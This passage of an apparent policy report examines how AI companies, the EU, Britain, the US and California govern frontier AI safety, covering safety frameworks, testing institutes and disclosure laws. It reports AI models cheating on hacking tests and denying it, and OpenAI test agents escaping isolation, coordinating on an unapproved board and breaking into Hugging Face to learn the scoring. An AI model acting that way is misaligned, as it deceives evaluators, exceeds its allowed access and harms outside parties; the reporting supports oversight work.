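Companies still had better access than other participants, since only model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. The Act itself gives providers the leading role and other groups a supporting one. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl that accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

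Towards the end of the drafting, Oueslati and the former Commission official Paul Nemitz complained that several American companies had privileged access and too much influence on the text. Oueslati co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the paper's account of the complaint is not independent.

The final code does contain demanding provisions. Providers of the most capable models must assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators take part in the assessment, and providers must allow a safety margin for what they don't know. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model.

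The independent chairs made the process more open than JTC 21's, but, as with accuracy, the provider still makes much of the judgement about what risk is acceptable. It also chooses the safeguards it considers "appropriate" and justifies them to the AI Office. Discrimination is not among the four dangers that every provider must assess.

Signing the code is voluntary. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused and has continued to oppose it publicly. Its refusal suggests that the code places some real demands on companies, or at least that Meta expected it to. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

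The AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. Companies that sign the code of practice must send the Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter. The Digital Omnibus also made the Office responsible for AI systems that run on a model from the same company.

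Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Office has the staff for this. In late 2025 it had 125 employees across six units, including lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists. The experts who led the code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. The office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British AI Security Institute. Base pay for comparable jobs in AI companies' European offices is typically $241,000 to $422,000.

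By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

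## AI companies' own safety frameworks and voluntary commitments

The safety frameworks that AI companies now send to the EU's AI Office began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and OpenAI followed that December. A framework describes a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the company tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether they make the model safe enough to release.

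When companies wrote the first safety frameworks, no law set minimum requirements for them. This was full delegation, so how well a framework protected the public depended on how closely the company's interests matched the public's.

### From a threshold to a release decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the lowest threshold for weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

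Only someone who knows laboratory work can judge which steps amateurs fail at and whether a model gets them past those steps. But applying the word "significantly" also requires a decision about risk. Suppose an amateur group's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 without the model and 3 in 100,000 with it. A biologist might be able to estimate both figures, but expertise in biology is not enough to decide whether the increase is large enough to matter.

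Testing also takes skill, because a poorly done test makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests before October 2024 had omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Its policy no longer names the decisive tests in advance. Anthropic's experts choose the tests and argue from the results, so they also decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner thought scientists could not avoid this judgement.

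For a model over this threshold, Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen requests and answers, though it relaxes this screening for some trusted users. It also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Choosing and testing these measures requires specialist knowledge.

Anthropic itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its policy recommends that every developer be able to make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Every three to six months its experts write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

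Anthropic's policy requires the report to explain why a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, so on paper the company counts society's gains and losses, not just its own. But the policy does not specify how large a risk is acceptable, and the people who decide run a company that benefits from releasing the model.

Most of the checks on that decision are internal. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can complain anonymously. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research.

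### Who decides when AI has sped up AI research

Anthropic considers that research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold increase in one year.

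In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace. Although AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress doesn't qualify.

Assessing the risks from automated R&D requires internal data on a company's experiments, staff and computing power. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained much of this data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold.

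Readers cannot judge that disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the public must now rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence instead of Anthropic's.

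Five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole, but they leave Anthropic a lot of room to decide when its own rule applies.

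### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Companies' revisions to their frameworks show the patterns expected from both learning and competition. Revisions based on what companies have learned should tighten the rules in some cases and relax them in others, while revisions driven by competition should mostly relax them, and companies may mention their rivals when explaining the changes.

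| Date and company | Change | Company's reason | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests about every six months instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | New knowledge |
| March 2025, Anthropic | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | To make clear which capabilities need stronger safeguards | New knowledge |
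| April 2025, OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | The rival would already have raised the risk | Competition |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse is likelier through jailbreaks than through theft | Unclear |
| February 2026, Anthropic | No unconditional promise to hold back an unsafe model | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | Competition |
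| July 2026, Anthropic | Research threshold requires an actual acceleration | It should detect runaway self-improvement | Unclear |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Wider monitoring of models during training | A security incident and a more capable model | New knowledge |

Changes to a safety framework can reflect new knowledge and still be convenient for the company. When Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing interval, it also disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late. Its explanation that rushing makes tests worse is believable, and it could have kept quiet about the delay. But a regulator who reached the same conclusion might have kept the deadline and asked for more testers.

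In the unclear cases, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed its commitments for honest or self-serving reasons. Anthropic gave a technical reason for dropping the requirement to protect a model against its own skilled employees, but it also had a financial one, because such protection is expensive. Anthropic also redefined the research threshold four months before announcing that it had met it. The timing looks suspicious, but an honest company could have made the same change then, because people tend to notice that a definition is vague only when they have to apply it.

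OpenAI's August 2026 revision tightened the rules after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it extended the monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its stronger models, and this monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the runs it covered. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

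In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for its release.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

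Part of this was a change of labels. In 2023 OpenAI graded a model's risk after adding safeguards, while under the 2025 version it grades the model's capability and judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. One critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible but said the document was not "much of a commitment" because it rarely specified how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

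The provision about rivals was a substantive change, though it has conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is relaxing its own requirements, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would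 lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals, for as long as its lead lasts. If every rival near that threshold has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

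The argument about rivals is reasonable in a single case. Suppose a careless company's model has already created a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and a second, similar model would raise it to 1.1 per cent. Withholding the second model prevents little harm. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level of protection for everyone. Anthropic wants to avoid this, so it requires its board and trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison.

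A company also needs to know how careful its rivals are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Information asymmetry therefore exists among AI companies as well as between them and the government. Nuclear utilities largely avoided this problem because INPO shared every plant's grade with all of them.

The change also weakens one of the original reasons for having frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, explains that a ban on training a powerful model without certain safeguards was meant to make the company hurry to build them. A company that can train the model anyway has less reason to hurry. GovAI still thought it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it would break. But it worried that other companies would use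 the change as an excuse.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals to create similar pressure. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished it in October 2026, almost three months early. This is an achievement, but the company both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

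Anthropic's policy rejects the expertise argument's conclusion that AI companies should regulate themselves. It says the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and label AI-generated images and sound. The White House attached no penalties and set up no system for monitoring compliance.

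*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the company met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

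The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest (83 per cent) and Apple lowest (13 per cent), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for paying or otherwise encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

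These scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept its promises but published nothing would get zero. The companies had mostly not promised to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The low score for protecting model weights may therefore exaggerate the problem. But at least one company documented each of the security measures, which suggests the others could have disclosed more.

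Other features of the method raised the scores. Many companies that make no images or sound received full marks for labelling them. The four labelling indicators are worth 13 per cent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because the scores have errors in both directions, 52 per cent is not an estimate of how many promises the companies kept.

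The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the researchers had no equivalent of the emissions records that made the Responsible Care studies possible. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 42.5 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments simply suited the first group's existing practices better.

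### What the frameworks made possible

The best argument for the frameworks is that companies wrote them when there were no public rules to follow. Anthropic published the first version of its policy 11 months before the EU AI Act entered into force, and all nine versions appeared before the Act's first technical standard took effect. OpenAI also turned research into procedure faster than most legislatures could. It concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and 11 days later it had published an account of its new safeguards.

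Lawmakers then began requiring companies to have a safety framework, through California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) adapted parts of its existing framework to explain how it meets such requirements. The law followed company practice here, as it had with the screening of DNA orders, and this supports Leung's weaker version of the expertise argument.

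Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that a commercial race to the bottom is also "very real".

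Companies can change their own safety rules quickly, which makes the rules useful but also easy to weaken. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the company's safety framework after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. The public then cannot object beforehand, whereas anyone could comment on a draft European standard.

### Anthropic delays its next model

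On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights before starting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up.

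Anthropic's six-week delay is good evidence that an AI company can restrain itself. Amodei noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay could erase much of any lead Anthropic has. In September, he had called for the whole industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out at the time that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide slowdown might protect the leader's position, but a delay by Anthropic alone does not. Amodei presents the delay as a voluntary step, not one the company's policy required, so it is better evidence about the people in charge than about the framework.

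Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate does not measure the public benefit of any improvements in security and alignment that the company makes in that time.

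As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a powerful new model to develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. The group expects this would delay full automation by about two months.

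## Government testing institutes and disclosure laws: how far outsiders can close the gap

Someone outside the companies would have to check that they had observed Amodei's proposed waiting period. The expertise argument assumes that regulators cannot acquire the knowledge to do this in time. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have tried to acquire it by setting up institutes that test frontier models, and California has tried by passing a law that requires the largest developers to disclose some of what they know.

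### What the British institute has found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and is part of Britain's science and technology department. Its main job is to test models before companies release them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the companies already knew about, but outside testers still found many to report after the companies had the first chance to find them.

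Testers need to check how a model reached its answers as well as how many are right. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Suppose a model appears to complete 50 of 100 such tasks, but found the answers to 15 of those 50 without doing the hacking. Counting only finished tasks gives a success rate of 50 per cent, although the model demonstrated the skill in only 35 tasks. An official who receives only the company's final score cannot detect the difference.

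A government that tests many companies' models can also learn things that no single company could easily find out. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone writing a rule about safeguards needs this figure because it indicates how long restricting one company's model can keep a skill from becoming widely available.

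These results count against the premise that regulators cannot acquire the knowledge in time. Britain built a capable testing team within three years, and other countries' institutes now use its testing software, Inspect.

AISI's access to models is much less secure, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The resulting loss of access was due to a foreign government, not to a shortage of skill or a company's secrecy. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted.

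Voluntary access may also compromise a tester's independence, because a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. There is no evidence that AISI has softened a finding, but the public would find it hard to tell if it had. Parliament could require access by law, though most frontier developers are American and could respond by releasing their models later in Britain.

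### Testing in the United States

The much smaller American institute, CAISI, also tests models under voluntary agreements and focuses on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to give CAISI access.

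With five large developers taking part, a sixth that refused would attract suspicion. Companies disclose for the same reason in models of verifiable evidence, where silence looks like bad news. But the public benefits from this pressure only if it learns something from the tests. In 2026 CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November CAISI had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the closer connection could bring CAISI more money and prominence.

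OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that companies do not always benefit from an ignorant regulator. A respected government test can reassure customers, and it may also weaken the case for stricter rules. No law specifically establishes CAISI yet, so an administration can easily redirect it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

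CAISI can stretch its small budget by working with private companies. Scale AI, for example, built DualChem, a test to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government gets a test it might have struggled to write, but a private company chooses which chemistry questions are used to measure danger. Publication at least lets other chemists object to that choice.

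### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gives the government a way to see some models before their release. The order concentrates on hacking. Several agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government secrets, then decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

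A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The order also directs the agency that had lacked access to Claude Mythos to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

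Every step is voluntary for the developer. TechTarget reported that an earlier draft provided for 90 days of access. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. If the testers find a serious danger on the 29th day, they can warn the company, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, although it may now have better information.

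Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but much less likely to be enough to invent a test for an unexpected danger. The value of the access therefore depends on how much work the agencies do between models.

The order also creates an information asymmetry in the other direction. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers may learn little about how the government judged their models because the test is classified, and they have few means of challenging the result. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

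Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's double role, in which the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, which could be done without publishing the test. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees.

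### Which tests governments should run themselves

US companies have also agreed to hire private auditors under a White House accord, which raises the question of whether governments need their own testers. To address it, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine existing inspection systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. They divided each inspection into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence.

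Public bodies did more of the work where a failure could badly hurt third parties, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where the information was sensitive. In aviation they were heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the government judged only the auditors.

Frontier AI scores high on all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that let the tester see inside the model instead of just sending it questions. Under public oversight, private firms could do much of the rest, including audits of a company's management and security. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

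That estimate is rough, and the study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure whether that division prevents accidents. The FAA is heavily involved in aviation, yet it delegated most of the MAX's certification to Boeing. Still, governments could hire hundreds of staff. AISI already has more than 100 technical people, and a few hundred salaries would be a small part of a large country's budget.

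### What companies publish when nobody makes them

Governments would need less testing capacity if companies published more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

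The fall may exaggerate the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers revised their questions and scored a somewhat different set of companies. Those changes do less to explain the gap between IBM, which scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and so has fewer secrets worth protecting.

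Voluntary publication cannot reliably close the access gap, because a company can stop publishing whenever a fact becomes embarrassing or useful to a rival, which is also when outsiders most want to know it.

### What California makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature accepted part of the expertise argument. It wrote in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that a better supply of evidence can help policymakers "leverage industry expertise". The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices.

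California's AI law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that discloses their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, approves of the law because it requires disclosure instead of specific technical measures or permission to release models.

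California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids them to punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it, though bad publicity from a lawsuit might.

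Much of this information goes to officials and not to the public. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries. Researchers can use these to see which kinds of accident are common, but customers can't use them to avoid careless companies because the summaries omit names.

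The law's definitions also determine which facts companies have to look for. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ten separate incidents that each caused $200 million in damage would total $2 billion, yet none would meet the threshold. Elected legislators chose these numbers and voters can read them, which is not true of the thresholds in most company frameworks.

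In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It says policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

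A year after the law passed, many of the choices that will determine its effect were still open. According to the Carnegie report, these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

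The later careers of the report's contributors illustrate the competition for people who could do verification work. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### Models that never leave the company

Government testing and most disclosure duties begin when a company prepares to release a model, but companies also use models internally, sometimes long before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat these internal models.

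Internal models can be riskier than public ones. Employees may use versions that comply with any request, because the refusals built into public models interfere with research. A company may also let an internal model change the company's code or start training other models, which no customer's chatbot can do.

Outsiders know far less than the company about models it uses only internally. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. An internal model produces none of these signals, so regulators may not know it exists. The disclosure argument fails for internal models because outsiders can't draw conclusions from a company's silence about a model they have never heard of.

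Kwon and Casper describe how a legal power that looks strong on paper can fail because officials don't know enough to use it. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which developer to ask. To work that out, they would need facts such as how much computing power a company has used, which they could demand only from a developer they had already identified. New York's law partly solves this problem by making large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally.

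SB 53 covers internal use more directly than most laws. Developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define. The state receives summaries instead of the underlying test results and has no independent way to check their accuracy. The attorney general could sue over a false summary, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

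Internal models also change continuously. If engineers improve a model by half a per cent every day, no single change seems worth reporting, but after 90 days the model is 57 per cent better than it was at the last quarterly summary. Companies decide which changes are large enough to trigger an extra disclosure.

The European code of practice has a similar gap. A company has to submit the detailed model report only when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the safety framework, which describes general procedures. They also learn of serious incidents, but only after they happen.

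These limits are defensible because a company tries out thousands of model versions, and reporting each one would overwhelm both the company and the regulator with paperwork. A law that covered too much could also discourage useful safety research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets information another way, by keeping inspectors at the plants with access to monitoring data. Without waiting for a report, an inspector inside an AI company could see which models employees were using, but would need to understand what they saw.

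### The Hugging Face break-in and the cryptography findings

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so they were the kind of system that regulators have trouble seeing. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together, and published its findings in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

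The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can understand a complicated failure inside a frontier company within weeks. But METR is a non-profit with no legal right to demand records, so it could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because the break-in had harmed another company and could not stay private. OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to invite outside investigators if the failure had harmed nobody outside the company.

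In the second episode, AI companies had knowledge that governments needed. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. In a joint statement in December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

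The US government mainly lacked the companies' models and results rather than skill, since it employs many skilled cryptographers. The companies acted responsibly by coming forward, and restricting access was sensible because publication might have helped attackers exploit the weaknesses before anyone could fix them.

But the companies also chose who could see the findings, and the public has to accept their assurance about the threat. Banks and hospitals that rely on the affected cryptography might have preferred an earlier warning, even at some risk of a leak. A mathematician can explain how an attack works and how much computing power it needs, but decisions about whom to warn first and how much danger to accept while they prepare concern other people's interests. No general US rule settled in advance how an AI company should make those decisions.

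### Evidence in public comments

Governments also learn about AI through public consultation. When a US agency proposes a rule, it normally invites written comments from anyone and must consider them. AI companies might dominate this process by submitting more technical evidence than officials or campaigners can match, a tactic scholars call information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short ones and copies from mass campaigns, and extracted the sources the remaining 2,664 cited. They then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

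Companies cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about nine for a civil society group's and nearly ten for a university's. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, so some companies may leave the documented argument to their trade associations.

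Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also observe that companies cite little evidence, which conflicts with their own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

Citation counts are a limited measure of evidence. A blog post and a clinical trial each count as one source. The counts also miss the information that makes companies' expertise valuable, because a company has nothing to cite when it describes its own unpublished test results. Companies with low counts may therefore still know more than anyone else, but the low counts do suggest that companies often ask officials to accept their claims on trust.

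An earlier RAND study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), seems to point the other way. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies' management of information. The experts worried that this influence would lead to weak rules or none.

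The two studies are compatible because they cover different parts of the process. Tran and colleagues counted what companies put on the public record, whereas the experts described influence through every channel, including private ones. A company that can brief a legislator in person, testify to Congress and pay lobbyists has less need for a heavily footnoted comment. Agenda-setting also happens before an agency asks for comments, because by then it has already decided which question to ask. Dickinson describes how companies can influence the agenda without deception, when policymakers recognise their own ignorance and turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

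Private briefings are also harder to check than public comments. If a company writes in a public comment that a test would take six months, a university laboratory can reply that it takes three weeks. The laboratory can't correct a claim made in a private meeting, so the official needs to know enough to doubt it or have a colleague at AISI or CAISI to ask.

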